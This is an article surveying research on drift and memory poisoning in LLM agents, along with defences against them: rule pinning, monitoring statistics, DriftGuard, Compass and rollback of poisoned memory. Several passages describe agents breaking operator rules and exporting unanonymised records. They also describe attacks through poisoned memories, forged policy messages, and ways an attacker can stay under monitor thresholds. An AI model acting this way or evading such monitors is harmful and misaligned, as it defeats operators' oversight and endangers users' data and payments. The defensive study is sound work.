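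Changing an agent's goal partway through can cause the same problem. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to demand lower emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, although Claude usually did with reasoning turned on. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

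Agents also drift when a rule conflicts with values they acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row under a system prompt rule. One rule told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while code comments gave reasons to check again before sensitive operations. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking that rule in all ten runs.

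That change made the code more secure, but it still departed from the operator's instructions. More worryingly, Grok Code Fast 1 exported user records without anonymising them, despite a rule requiring anonymisation. The researchers wrote the comments to pressure the agents, but programmers leave similar comments in good faith.

### Shortcuts learned from success

Some agents save lessons from finished tasks and reuse them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to harmful behaviour. In their test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it used. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

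A single incident can trigger drift. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its previously stable safety collapsed at round 60.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which the agent's past experience favoured a harmful shortcut. On average, models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 72% of them, and never did so without that experience in memory. Because the researchers made up these histories, the figure doesn't measure how often real experience would mislead an agent.

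Experience from harmless tasks can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models collect experience from ordinary tasks and then tested them on harmful requests. All seven became less safe. On one web test, GPT-4o went from carrying out 37% of harmful requests to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 22%.

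When the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so longer prompts weren't the cause. Their explanation is that stored experience describes how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Retrieving more entries made GPT-4o less safe, even though each entry was harmless.

Agents that save the tools they write can save security flaws with them. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool built for a harmless first task could be reused in a second where security mattered. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. For example, a tool for unpacking archives might let a hostile archive write files outside the chosen folder. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes,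 which can identify patients.

### Whether drift levels off

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that the task success rate will fall from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%, or 37 percentage points. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not deployed agents, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions. The paper's limitations section obscures this by describing the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services.

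The comparison is also partly circular. Rath scores runs on 12 measures, including how often people had to intervene and how often the agents agreed with each other, then compares low-scoring runs with high-scoring ones. The scoring partly guarantees the finding that low-scoring runs had more interventions and conflicts. Task success isn't one of the 12 measures, so comparing it avoids this problem, but comparing the least stable runs with the most stable ones doesn't show how far an average agent declines.

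Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested real models and found that drift levelled off. At each turn, they measured the distance between a model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on the goal. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change = *a* + *b* × D

where D is the current distance. If *b* is negative, large distances tend to shrink, and the distance settles around −*a* ÷ *b*. Suppose *a* is 4.08 and *b* is −0.2, so that this level is 20.4. At a distance of 25, the expected change is 4.08 − 5 = −0.92, which brings the model closer to the reference. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal during the conversation.

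This is weak evidence about agents that run for months. The conversations lasted about eight to ten turns, and in the more realistic tests the models played customers rather than working agents. With so few turns, even a series that wanders at random will often give a negative *b*.

An agent's behavior can also drift to an unsafe level and stay there. In Zhao and colleagues' household simulation, the rate of harmful actions rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting point. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

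### How attackers benefit from drift

An attacker can exploit a rule's absence even if the agent lost the rule by accident. If the purchasing agent has lost its ban on sending prices outside the company, a competitor might get them by asking in a polite email with no hidden instruction. The competitor doesn't need to know when the rule disappeared, because it can easily send the same email every month.

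Forgotten permissions increase the damage an attack can do. If the purchasing agent still has write access to the supplier register, a prompt injection could make it change a supplier's bank details. A payment check that compares account numbers with the register would then approve the false account number.

Anyone who discovers that a customer-service agent has learned to grant refunds can profit from it. Saebo and colleagues warn that someone who can add comments to a codebase could invent security concerns to make an agent ignore its instructions. An attack is also harder to spot when the agent's normal behaviour has already changed.

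### Keeping rules in place

Software can prevent the loss of rules with a method Chen calls Constraint Pinning, which stores each rule separately, inserts it word for word after every compaction and checks that it is still there. With this method, agents broke no rules in 189 runs across the seven models. The rules took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Agents also completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule was left in the conversation.

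Reloading works only for written rules, and agents can still be misled about whether a rule applies. A forged operator message saying that a new policy had replaced the pinned rules led to violations in 17% of runs. Adding a statement that nothing in the conversation could override the rules lowered the rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that operators need to be able to change rules through a channel separate from the text the model reads.

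Operators can also keep rules outside the memory that the software compacts or the agent edits. In Chen's tests, compaction didn't increase violations of rules in a protected system message. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when in a memory entry and 33 when in a tool's output. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the file that supplies the system message, or it could rewrite its own rules.

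Keeping a rule in the context window doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. GPT-5 mini broke its rule in the coding tests even though the rule was in the system prompt. A payment tool can enforce a spending limit by checking the amount itself, whatever the context window contains. Rules that require judgement, such as keeping emails polite, are harder to enforce this way.

### Rechecking facts, models and permissions

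An expiry date prompts someone to recheck a stored fact. If each supplier's delivery terms have a 2% chance of changing in any month, about 22% of the entries (1 − 0.98¹²) would be out of date after a year without checks. Checking every three months would keep the share below about 6%.

An expired fact should trigger a check instead of disappearing. Safety rules shouldn't expire automatically, because the agent would then lose them, as it does when a summary omits them. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the software should mark the old one as replaced, so that a search for current information returns only the new one.

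An operator can control changes in the model by pinning the version, which means requesting a specific release instead of whatever the provider currently offers under a general name. Before switching releases, the operator runs a fixed set of regression tests to check that the agent still behaves as required. These tests should include old conversation histories, because some models that Menon and colleagues tested held their goal from a clean start but drifted when they inherited another model's history. The agent also needs retesting when the summariser changes. In Chen's experiment, GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's.

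An agent that breaks no rules in 27 runs could still have a true violation rate of up to 10.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a violation. Pinning the model version only postpones the change if the provider eventually withdraws that version.

Permissions can have end dates too. Write access for a one-week clean-up should end after a week unless an employee renews it and gives a reason. Renewals can interrupt legitimate work and, like other frequent approval requests, become a formality. Short terms therefore best suit the permissions that could do the most harm. The experiments by Chen, Menon, Shao and their colleagues didn't test expiry dates or permission renewal, so the case for both rests on reasoning.

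### Limits on self-written skills

The simplest control Shao and colleagues tried was to instruct the coding agent to treat memories as references instead of rules. This raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the cases with harmful shortcuts, it reduced unsafe choices from 72% to 51%.

An agent can also store examples of requests it refused. Zhao and colleagues found that this limited the rise in harmful actions but made agents refuse more harmless requests.

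A similar instruction made a larger difference when agents turned outside code into tools. Shao and colleagues created 371 malicious samples by hiding harmful code in eight popular software projects. Qwen3-235B rejected 7% of the samples by default and 69% when told to assess their safety first. For tools that agents write themselves, the team proposes scanning the code before saving it and having a second model check it whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting, but they didn't test this.

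A stricter option is to keep the set of skills fixed between reviews. The agent can propose a new skill, but the software adds it only after it passes regression tests and human review. If the purchasing agent proposed skipping the purchase-order check, a test with an invoice that matches no order would expose the problem. However, the agent would learn more slowly, and the tests would catch only the shortcuts that somebody had thought to test for.

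## Monitoring for drift

Monitoring can find failures that regression tests miss because it compares what an agent does now with what it did when somebody last approved its behaviour. The operator must choose what to record, which period to use as the baseline, which statistic to use and how to respond to an alarm. If these choices are poor, the monitor can fail to raise an alarm even when the agent takes the riskiest kind of action twice as often.

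### What to record

A useful log for the purchasing agent would include every tool call with its arguments, the recipients of messages and payments, changes to memory, refusals, requests for approval and the answers to a fixed set of test tasks. The arguments matter because April's fraudulent payment is an ordinary call to the payment tool, so April would look the same as March in a log that only counted calls.

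The position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches 14 kinds of threat to the records that could reveal them. For retrieval, it proposes logging the identifier, rank, source and hash of each passage. If one passage keeps dominating the results for unrelated users, somebody may have planted it. The paper also lists changed settings and refreshed search indexes among the causes of drift, so the log should show which versions the agent was using.

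The agent shouldn't be able to edit this log. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a paper on agents in financial institutions, recommends an append-only log that makes tampering evident. The risk team should be able to read it without going through the department that runs the agent.

### The population stability index

Suppose somebody reviewed the purchasing agent's work in March and found it acceptable. At that time, 70% of its actions read data, 25% wrote to the company's own systems and 5% sent something outside the company. By June the shares are 60%, 28% and 12%. The population stability index (PSI), a standard measure in banking, compares the two mixes:

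PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*)

where *e* is the expected share of each kind of action, *a* is the actual share, and Σ means adding up the results for all kinds.

| Action | Expected, *e* | Actual, *a* | *a* − *e* | ln(*a* ÷ *e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Write | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.113 | 0.003 |
| Send outside | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.875 | 0.061 |
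| Total | | | | | 0.080 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action. So this change would raise no alarm, even though the share of actions that send something outside has more than doubled.

The 0.1 level doesn't depend on how many actions the agent performs. If it performs 1,000 a week, and the baseline is much larger, chance would push the PSI above 0.006 in only about one week in 20. A PSI of 0.08 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. But with an alarm level of 0.006, harmless changes would also set off the alarm, such as four percentage points moving from reading to writing, because the formula gives no extra weight to riskier actions like sending data outside. The PSI also doesn't measure volume. If the agent does twice as much of everything, the shares stay the same and the PSI is zero.

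### Adding up small increases

It is usually better to monitor a risky action separately. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up how far a daily count exceeds its baseline, after subtracting a small allowance for ordinary variation:

today's sum = yesterday's sum + today's count − baseline − allowance

If the result is negative, the sum goes back to zero. An alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold.

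Suppose the agent normally sends 10 outside messages a day, the allowance is 2 and the threshold is 15. If the average rises to 14, the sum grows by 14 − 10 − 2 = 2 a day on average. It takes 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 days to reach the threshold, so the alarm comes after about eight days. With these invented counts, which average 14, it comes on the eighth day:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
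| Messages | 13 | 16 | 11 | 15 | 17 | 12 | 15 | 13 |
| Sum | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 16 |

A rule that flagged any day with more than 20 messages would have missed all of this, and so would the PSI. If the agent performs 200 actions a day, the rise from 10 to 14 messages increases their share of actions from 5% to 7%, for a PSI of about 0.007.

The test raises more false alarms when the count normally varies more. If messages go out independently, a daily count averaging 10 has a standard deviation of about 3, and false alarms should be years apart. Real messages tend to come in bursts, for example at the end of the month, which raises the standard deviation. If it were 6, there would be a false alarm roughly every five weeks. The operator should try the settings on past logs before relying on them.

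### Baselines that move

An operator may update the baseline every week to keep up with changes in the business. Suppose the daily average then rises by one message each week, starting from 10. The excess over the previous week's average is always about 1, which is less than the allowance of 2, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After a year, the agent sends 62 outside messages a day, and the test has probably never raised an alarm. With the baseline fixed at 10, the same test would raise an alarm after about four weeks.

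A fixed baseline also goes out of date, because companies take on new suppliers and agents get new tasks. The operator can run both comparisons, using last week's figures to find sudden changes and the approved baseline to find slow ones. The approved baseline should change only after someone has reviewed and accepted the new behaviour.

### Repeating the same test tasks

The operator can check for drift with a fixed set of test tasks, which changes in the users' work don't affect. Every week, the operator could give the purchasing agent the same 50 tasks, including an invoice with an unfamiliar account number that the agent should hold for approval. The tests have to use a copy of the agent's current memory. Tests with an empty memory would miss the effects of anything the agent had learned, and if the tests used the real memory, the agent might store the test invoices as genuine.

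*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeated test tasks while agents accumulated memories from unrelated, harmless work, across eight memory designs and three deployment scenarios. The paper calls the risk from these memories "temporal memory contamination" and reports that it could be detected before the model generated its answer.

Small test sets are slow to reveal drift. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 6%, the expected number of failures in a weekly run of 50 tasks rises from one to three. But three or more failures would also occur by chance in about 8% of weeks at the old rate, so one such week is weak evidence of drift. A cumulative sum of the weekly failures gives better evidence because it combines results from several weeks. The tests can also miss a narrow change altogether, such as a false account number that affects only tasks involving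 one supplier.

### Monitoring the sequence of steps

The sequence of steps an agent takes in a task, called its trajectory, can reveal more than a count of those steps. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied attacks that store an address in memory and later make the agent email data to it. Such an attack works only if the agent looks up the address in memory before it sends the email. A rule that flags this order had an AUC of 0.956. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless session, and guessing scores 0.5. A classifier using 19 features of the trajectory had an AUC of 0.990.

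The rule works only if the agent retrieves memories with a visible tool call, and many memory systems insert them into the context automatically. Against injections that bypassed memory, the AUC was 0.541, little better than guessing. An agent that routinely looks up customers' addresses before writing to them would probably also trigger the rule repeatedly during normal work.

Narayanan and Nagaraj monitor the agent's written reasoning. They object that statistics on outputs can miss important changes: an agent may keep approving 73% of credit applications but start approving them for different reasons, which an attacker could exploit. Their method turns the reasoning from each task into an embedding. It averages the embeddings from at least 500 approved tasks, for the riskiest agents, and compares the result with the average of the latest 100:

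distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction. Before using the 500 tasks as a baseline, the operator has to check that they cover the agent's full range of work, including unusual and hostile inputs, and that their embeddings are not too scattered. People also have to read at least 10% of the reasoning and judge it acceptable.

The alarm level can cause many false alarms if it is calibrated with different sample sizes from those used in monitoring. For example, an operator might split the 500 embeddings into two halves, measure how far apart the two averages fall by chance, and set the level so that only 5% of unchanged agents should exceed it. In a simulation by Narayanan and Nagaraj, a level set this way flagged about 90% of the unchanged high-risk agents, because an average of 100 embeddings varies more than an average of 250. The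 variation is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 during calibration but to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in use, so the distances are about 50% larger even when nothing has changed. Repeatedly drawing samples of 500 and 100 during calibration removes the mismatch.

With this correction, the monitor flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the ten that hadn't. However, the simulation used random vectors instead of real reasoning, and no LLM. The simulated drift was also large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm level, so the result is little evidence of how well the monitor detects small changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision.

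### Nautilus Compass

Nautilus Compass is an open-source tool for coding agents. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, who works for the company behind it, describes how it compares each message from the user with two lists of short texts called anchors. Positive anchors describe good working habits, such as checking a live website after an update. Negative anchors describe known mistakes, such as assuming that the update worked. The software finds the three closest anchors on each list, averages their similarities to the message and subtracts:

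score = similarity to positive anchors − similarity to negative anchors

A score above 0.05 counts as aligned and one below −0.032 as a deviation. If the similarities are 0.60 and 0.65, the score is −0.05, which is a deviation, so the software adds a warning to the agent's context that quotes the matching anchors. A single very close match with a negative anchor also triggers the warning.

The wording of the anchors had a large effect. The AUC was 0.51 when the anchors were general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness". Rewriting them to describe concrete tasks in the style of users' messages raised it to 0.79, and further changes raised it to 0.92. Those figures come from 100 synthetic messages. The AUC was 0.83 on messages from real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, using labels from an LLM judge.

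Compass scores the user's message, not the agent's actions. An employee who asks the purchasing agent to pay an invoice will use much the same words whether the agent's memory holds the right account number or a false one, so the score won't change. Compass may detect that a conversation is heading towards a familiar mistake, but it can't show that the agent has made one.

Wang also tested whether the warnings improved the behaviour of six models. The warnings made the models significantly less likely to fabricate things, but had no significant effect on the other three measures. The models got slightly worse at refusing destructive requests, perhaps because the warning quotes the bad behaviour. An operator could avoid that problem by sending the warning to a person instead of adding it to the agent's context.

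### DriftGuard

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) estimates whether a particular memory is about to change what the agent does. The paper uses "memory drift" to mean that a hostile or misleading memory diverts the agent, which can happen in a single step. Its method is therefore closer to the memory defences than to a statistic that tracks gradual change.

The training data comes from replaying tasks. At a given point in a task, the software lets the agent continue twice from the same state, once with its memories unchanged and once after an LLM has removed any suspected harmful content from one of them. It then asks four yes-or-no questions about the edit:

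- Did the agent's next action change?
- Did an attack that had succeeded now fail?
- Did a violation of policy disappear?
- Did a task that had failed now succeed?

The software repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority answer to each question. Replaying every memory like this would be too slow while the agent is working, so Pan and colleagues trained a small, seven-billion-parameter model to predict the four answers before the agent acts. The highest of the four predictions is the memory's risk score. If the score is above a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory to remove the harmful part.

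These are the results for an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna, at a setting that flags 10% of harmless memories. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Test set | Retrieved memories that cause drift | Share of these caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 73% | 46% |
| MINJA | 6.4% | 67% | 31% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55% | 19% |

Claude Opus 5, prompted with some examples of the same task, caught 56%, 53% and 40%. DriftGuard is clearly better, but on MPBench it still misses nearly half of the memories that cause drift, and four out of five of its flags are wrong. As with filters on incoming content, harmful items are so rare that false alarms outnumber them.

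DriftGuard rewrites memories instead of deleting them, so false alarms do less damage. On Mem2ActBench, a test of agents that act on what they remember, DriftGuard cut the success rate of dormant attacks from 77% to 3%, while A-MemGuard cut it to 12%. The agent completed 56% of its tasks with DriftGuard, up from 12% with no defence. The threshold for rewriting in that test was 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, so DriftGuard probably rewrote many harmless memories too. When Pan and colleagues moved the threshold close to zero, DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory and the agent completed far fewer tasks.

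The training method edits one memory at a time, so it can miss a cause that appears in more than one entry. If two entries contain the same false account number, removing it from one doesn't stop the payment from going to the attacker, so the training data records neither entry as a cause. Pan and colleagues list such interactions between memories as a limitation. They also don't guarantee that rewriting stays safe against new kinds of attack, and the attacks in their tests weren't designed to beat DriftGuard.

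### Attacks that look normal at every step

In a study published in IEEE Access, Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory. They examined whether the attacks succeeded and how the agents' behaviour changed over time. The four kinds of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift.

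In an article in Stuff, the Regina researcher explains that slow drift and backdoor triggers were the hardest to catch by judging each step separately. Their effects appeared only in later interactions, and the agents' behaviour was hard to tell from normal "through much of an interaction". The article gives no step counts or detection rates, so it doesn't show how much warning a monitor would have.

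In some attacks, the behaviour looked more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next, before the attack took effect. Monitors that close an alert once readings return to normal can miss this pattern. A cumulative sum can miss it too, because a quiet week can bring the sum back to zero. With a record of earlier peaks, a reviewer could see, for example, that an agent had come close to the threshold three times in two months.

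### Responding to an alarm

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not why. If the purchasing agent sends more messages outside the company, it may have lost a rule, learned a bad habit or retrieved a poisoned memory, or the company may have more suppliers. Stopping the agent at every alarm would be expensive, and staff would soon raise the alarm threshold.

Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore propose two levels of response. If the distance is above the alarm level but no more than 1.5 times as high, the agent keeps working while a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. If the distance is higher, or nobody has resolved the first alarm by a deadline, the software suspends the agent until it passes its full validation tests again. Any agents that depend on its output stop too.

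A company could add a step between these two. After a first alarm, the purchasing agent could keep answering questions and preparing orders, but a person would have to approve each message and payment. The reviewer would first check what else changed around the same time, such as the model version, the system prompt or a batch of new memories. If the check points to a poisoned entry, somebody has to trace and remove it.

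Some changes require a response before any monitoring statistic changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent if the hash of its system prompt differs from the approved one, or whenever the provider releases a new version of the model. After a new release, they would also build a new baseline to replace the old one. This is safe but disruptive for a company that uses the latest model, since each release would stop its agents until they passed the tests again.

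### False alarms when the work changes

If the company signs up 20 new suppliers, its purchasing agent will send more messages for a legitimate reason. Counting messages per order instead of per day removes much of this effect. The operator can also compare several agents that do the same work, because a busy season should affect all of them while a poisoned memory may affect only one. But if the agents share a memory or a model, they can all go wrong together.

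Compass at first raised false alerts because it scored automatic notices from the coding tool as if the user had written them, and their technical vocabulary matched negative anchors. Wang estimates that skipping these notices cut false alerts by 80% in Wang's own sessions.

### Slow attackers and contaminated baselines

An attacker who knows a monitor's settings can avoid triggering it. In the CUSUM example, one extra message a day would stay within the allowance, and over a year the attacker could send out 365 messages, enough to copy a price list. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that somebody who knows the baseline could manipulate an agent while keeping its reasoning close enough to the average to avoid detection. One of the five long-running attacks in the *AgentLAB* benchmark (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gradually shifts an agent's objective, and it would be a natural test for monitors.

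Some attacks cause no drift. The purchasing fraud needs only one payment, and one payment among 40 a day hardly changes any average. The payment check for unfamiliar accounts is meant to stop this fraud.

A baseline can also contain the attack. If the company records it in April, after the false account number has entered the agent's memory, payments to that account look normal, and paying the right account would look like drift. Reviewing a sample of the baseline helps only if the reviewer checks the facts as well as the reasoning, because an agent can reason correctly from a false number.

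Monitors that learn from feedback are exposed for longer. When users mark a Compass alert as false, the software can turn their message into a new positive anchor, so one careless mark makes similar messages harder to flag. Compass limits this risk by accepting a new set of anchors only if it scores better on a test set. Monitors can also become too restrictive. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), a defence that learns from real attacks writes a policy that keeps blocking them but causes a lasting loss of availability.

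### The cost of monitoring and the privacy of logs

Counting actions takes almost no extra time once the log exists, whereas methods that read content take longer. DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds per task, mostly for rewriting, compared with 6.2 seconds for A-MemGuard and 17.2 for SMSR. Replaying the task for every memory would have taken roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard. These figures leave out the replays that produce the training data. Human review can take more time than the computation. If reading one transcript takes ten minutes, approving 10% of a 500-task baseline takes more than eight hours, and the review must be repeated for every new model version.

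A detailed log contains emails, account numbers and employees' questions, so anyone who steals it learns more than they would from the agent's memory. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend keeping the full reasoning and tool results for as long as the institution keeps other model records, typically seven years. Keeping them this long helps investigators but may conflict with a duty to delete personal data.

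Much of the monitoring can work without readable text. The software can replace each recipient's address with a code computed using a secret key. The same address always produces the same code, so the monitor can still count new recipients. The company could keep these codes and the daily counts for years but delete the full text after 90 days. However, slow drift may take longer than 90 days to show, so if the alarm goes off in July, the log entry for the PDF that arrived in March will already have been deleted.

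### Evidence from deployed systems

Of these monitors, only Compass has results from real sessions, and those results measure how well it classifies messages but not whether it prevented any harm. DriftGuard's results come from benchmarks, the monitor for written reasoning has been tested only on synthetic data, and the 2,614 attacks were simulated.

There is better evidence that people attempt such attacks, including the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft reported. The links' effectiveness varied by platform and over time. Practitioners quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) say that memory poisoning is still mainly something researchers demonstrate and that few attackers use it.

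A company that has never had an alarm therefore can't tell whether its agents are stable or its monitor doesn't work. It can test the monitor by creating harmless drift, for example by making the purchasing agent send four extra messages a day to a mailbox the company owns. With the settings in the CUSUM example, the alarm should go off after about eight days.

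## Tracing, rolling back and deleting bad data

Suppose the real supplier phones at the end of April to ask why nobody has paid it. An employee opens the purchasing agent's memory, finds the false account number and deletes it. In May the agent pays the wrong account again, because a summary from March also contains the number.

Lin and colleagues explain that deletion often fails because one memory can leave many traces. In the purchasing case, these traces could include:

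| Place | What may remain |
|---|---|
| Raw session log | The PDF's text, which the software could later summarise into memory again |
| Summaries | A sentence saying that the supplier has changed banks |
| Search index | An embedding of the deleted entry, perhaps stored with its text |
| Skills | A payment procedure with the account number filled in |
| Shared knowledge base | The PDF itself |
| Other agents | A note that the accounting agent saved from a message |

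The problem can also grow as the agent works, because later sessions can retrieve the poison and its effects accumulate, as *MemoryDojo* describes.

Correcting the agent in conversation doesn't solve this either. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how an agent can relapse after a user's correction because the poisoned entry is still in memory and later tasks retrieve it. Waiting doesn't help much. In tests of the *MemPoison* attack, planted entries stayed highly effective after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the memory system merged, updated and forgot entries. The merging also damaged genuine memories, and the agent's accuracy fell from 93% to 81%.

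### Stopping writes and preserving evidence

The operator should stop new memory writes before cleaning anything, because each further session can copy the poisoned data into another entry. The software should also stop returning the suspect entry and hold any payments that rely on it. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blocks retrieval first by adding the entry's identifier to a blocklist that searches check, then looks for anything derived from the entry.

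Before deleting anything, the operator should copy the memory, the search index, the session logs and the original PDF to a place the agent can't search. Deleting the bad entry first could destroy the links that show which summaries came from it. The operator should also pause automatic log deletion, or the log entry for the PDF may disappear during the investigation.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

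If the software recorded lineage, an investigator can follow it back from the payment to the PDF. Without such a record, the investigator has to work from the wrong answer. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, does this for knowledge bases:

1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer to it.
2. The software repeats the search and retrieves the five closest passages.
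3. An LLM judges whether each passage pushes the reader towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
4. The software removes the passages that the LLM flags and searches again. It stops once it has found five passages that the LLM considers harmless.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three attacks and three datasets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. Asking the model which passages it had used missed 17–33% of PoisonedRAG's texts, although it worked about as well as RAGForensics on injected instructions. Zhang and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to fool the judge, one of which put the correct answer inside the poisoned text. At most 4.7% of these texts escaped detection, but both attacks used simple fixed additions, and the results for filters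 suggest that an automated search would find additions that fool the judge more often.

RAGForensics also has a way to recognise errors not caused by poisoning. If the system still gives the same wrong answer after the flagged passages are removed, the error probably comes from the model. The method doesn't work for attacks that cause random wrong answers instead of a chosen one. It also depends on somebody noticing the error, and in the purchasing case that happens only when the supplier phones.

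Another risk, which the tests don't cover, is that the judge doesn't check whether a document is true. If an attacker reports a correct account number as wrong, RAGForensics would presumably flag the genuine documents that contain it. A person should therefore check the complaint before the software deletes anything.

A poisoned passage may also contain useful information. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a system that tries to find the exact characters responsible for a wrong answer, so that an operator could remove one sentence and keep the rest.

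### Restoring a snapshot or deleting by lineage

Suppose the purchasing agent saves 40 entries a day. The false account number enters its memory on day 3, and somebody finds it at the end of day 30. Restoring the snapshot from the end of day 2 discards everything the agent saved on days 3 to 30:

28 × 40 = 1,120 entries

Deletion by lineage might remove only 16 entries, the original and the 15 that the agent derived from it, and keep the other 1,104. But this removes all the poison only if the lineage is complete. If the software has an independent 95% chance of recording each of the 15 links, the chance that it recorded all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. That leaves about a 54% chance that at least one poisoned entry survives.

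An operator can combine the two methods by restoring the day-2 snapshot and then adding back only the later entries whose recorded sources are all clean. This also excludes later entries with no recorded source, which deletion by lineage would leave in place.

Restoring the day-2 snapshot also brings back everything else from that day, such as an old approval limit or personal data the company has since deleted. If the company keeps only the last two weeks of snapshots, all of them contain the poisoned data.

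Deletion by lineage is harder when a summary has several sources. Wang and colleagues' software deletes a derived item unless other entries still support it. This is risky with poisoned data, because a summary of ten notes can have nine good sources and still contain the false account number. It would be safer to delete the summary and write a new one from the nine good notes.

### Purging by source and OWASP Agent Memory Guard

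Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven recovery procedures on a memory with 30 poisoned entries of five kinds. The score is

recovery = harmonic mean of (poison removed, useful memory kept) × resistance to re-emergence

where each part runs from 0 to 1. Doing nothing scores 0 because it removes no poison, and wiping the memory scores 0 because it keeps nothing useful.

Deleting every entry from an untrusted source did best, scoring 0.64 and removing four of the five kinds of poison. It missed poison embedded in an otherwise genuine entry from a trusted source, which no automatic procedure could remove without destroying the genuine part. Munirathinam's recovery tool holds such entries for a person to review. Munirathinam also built the benchmark, so these results need independent confirmation.

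In the purchasing case, this procedure would delete the false account number if its label had survived. It would also delete every genuine delivery date that arrived by email.

*Agent Memory Guard*, an open-source tool from the software security non-profit OWASP, can restore an agent's memory from snapshots. It checks every read from and write to that memory for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets, unusual sizes and rapid changes, and can allow, redact, quarantine or block an entry. It also uses hashes to detect tampering with values that should never change, such as a user's identity. It logs each decision, which can help an investigator choose which snapshot to restore.

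The security company Kiteworks, in *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory*, quotes a detection rate of 92.5% with no false alarms, but that figure doesn't measure recovery. The tool's content detectors scored 0.036 when Munirathinam used them to decide what to delete, because they look for injections and secrets rather than plausible false facts. This test didn't cover the tool's snapshots, which would remove a false account number as effectively as any other entry if the operator chose the right date.

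### Marking an entry as invalid

Some memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it as evidence. The mark protects the agent only if searches take it into account. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a revoked company policy and its replacement. They then asked agents to decide on an action that the old policy allowed and the new one prohibited.

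Graphiti returned the revoked policy by default, and Mem0 did so with a non-default setting. Both ranked it above its replacement in all nine scenarios, and the agents took the prohibited action in 43% of trials. Telling the model to ignore superseded facts lowered that rate only to 37%, because nothing in the context showed which policy was out of date. Filtering out revoked entries during the search lowered the rate to zero across 1,620 trials.

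Zep, another of the five, returned revoked entries without their status, so an application couldn't filter them out. When the systems had to detect a policy change from ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old policy in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six, while the other three never did.

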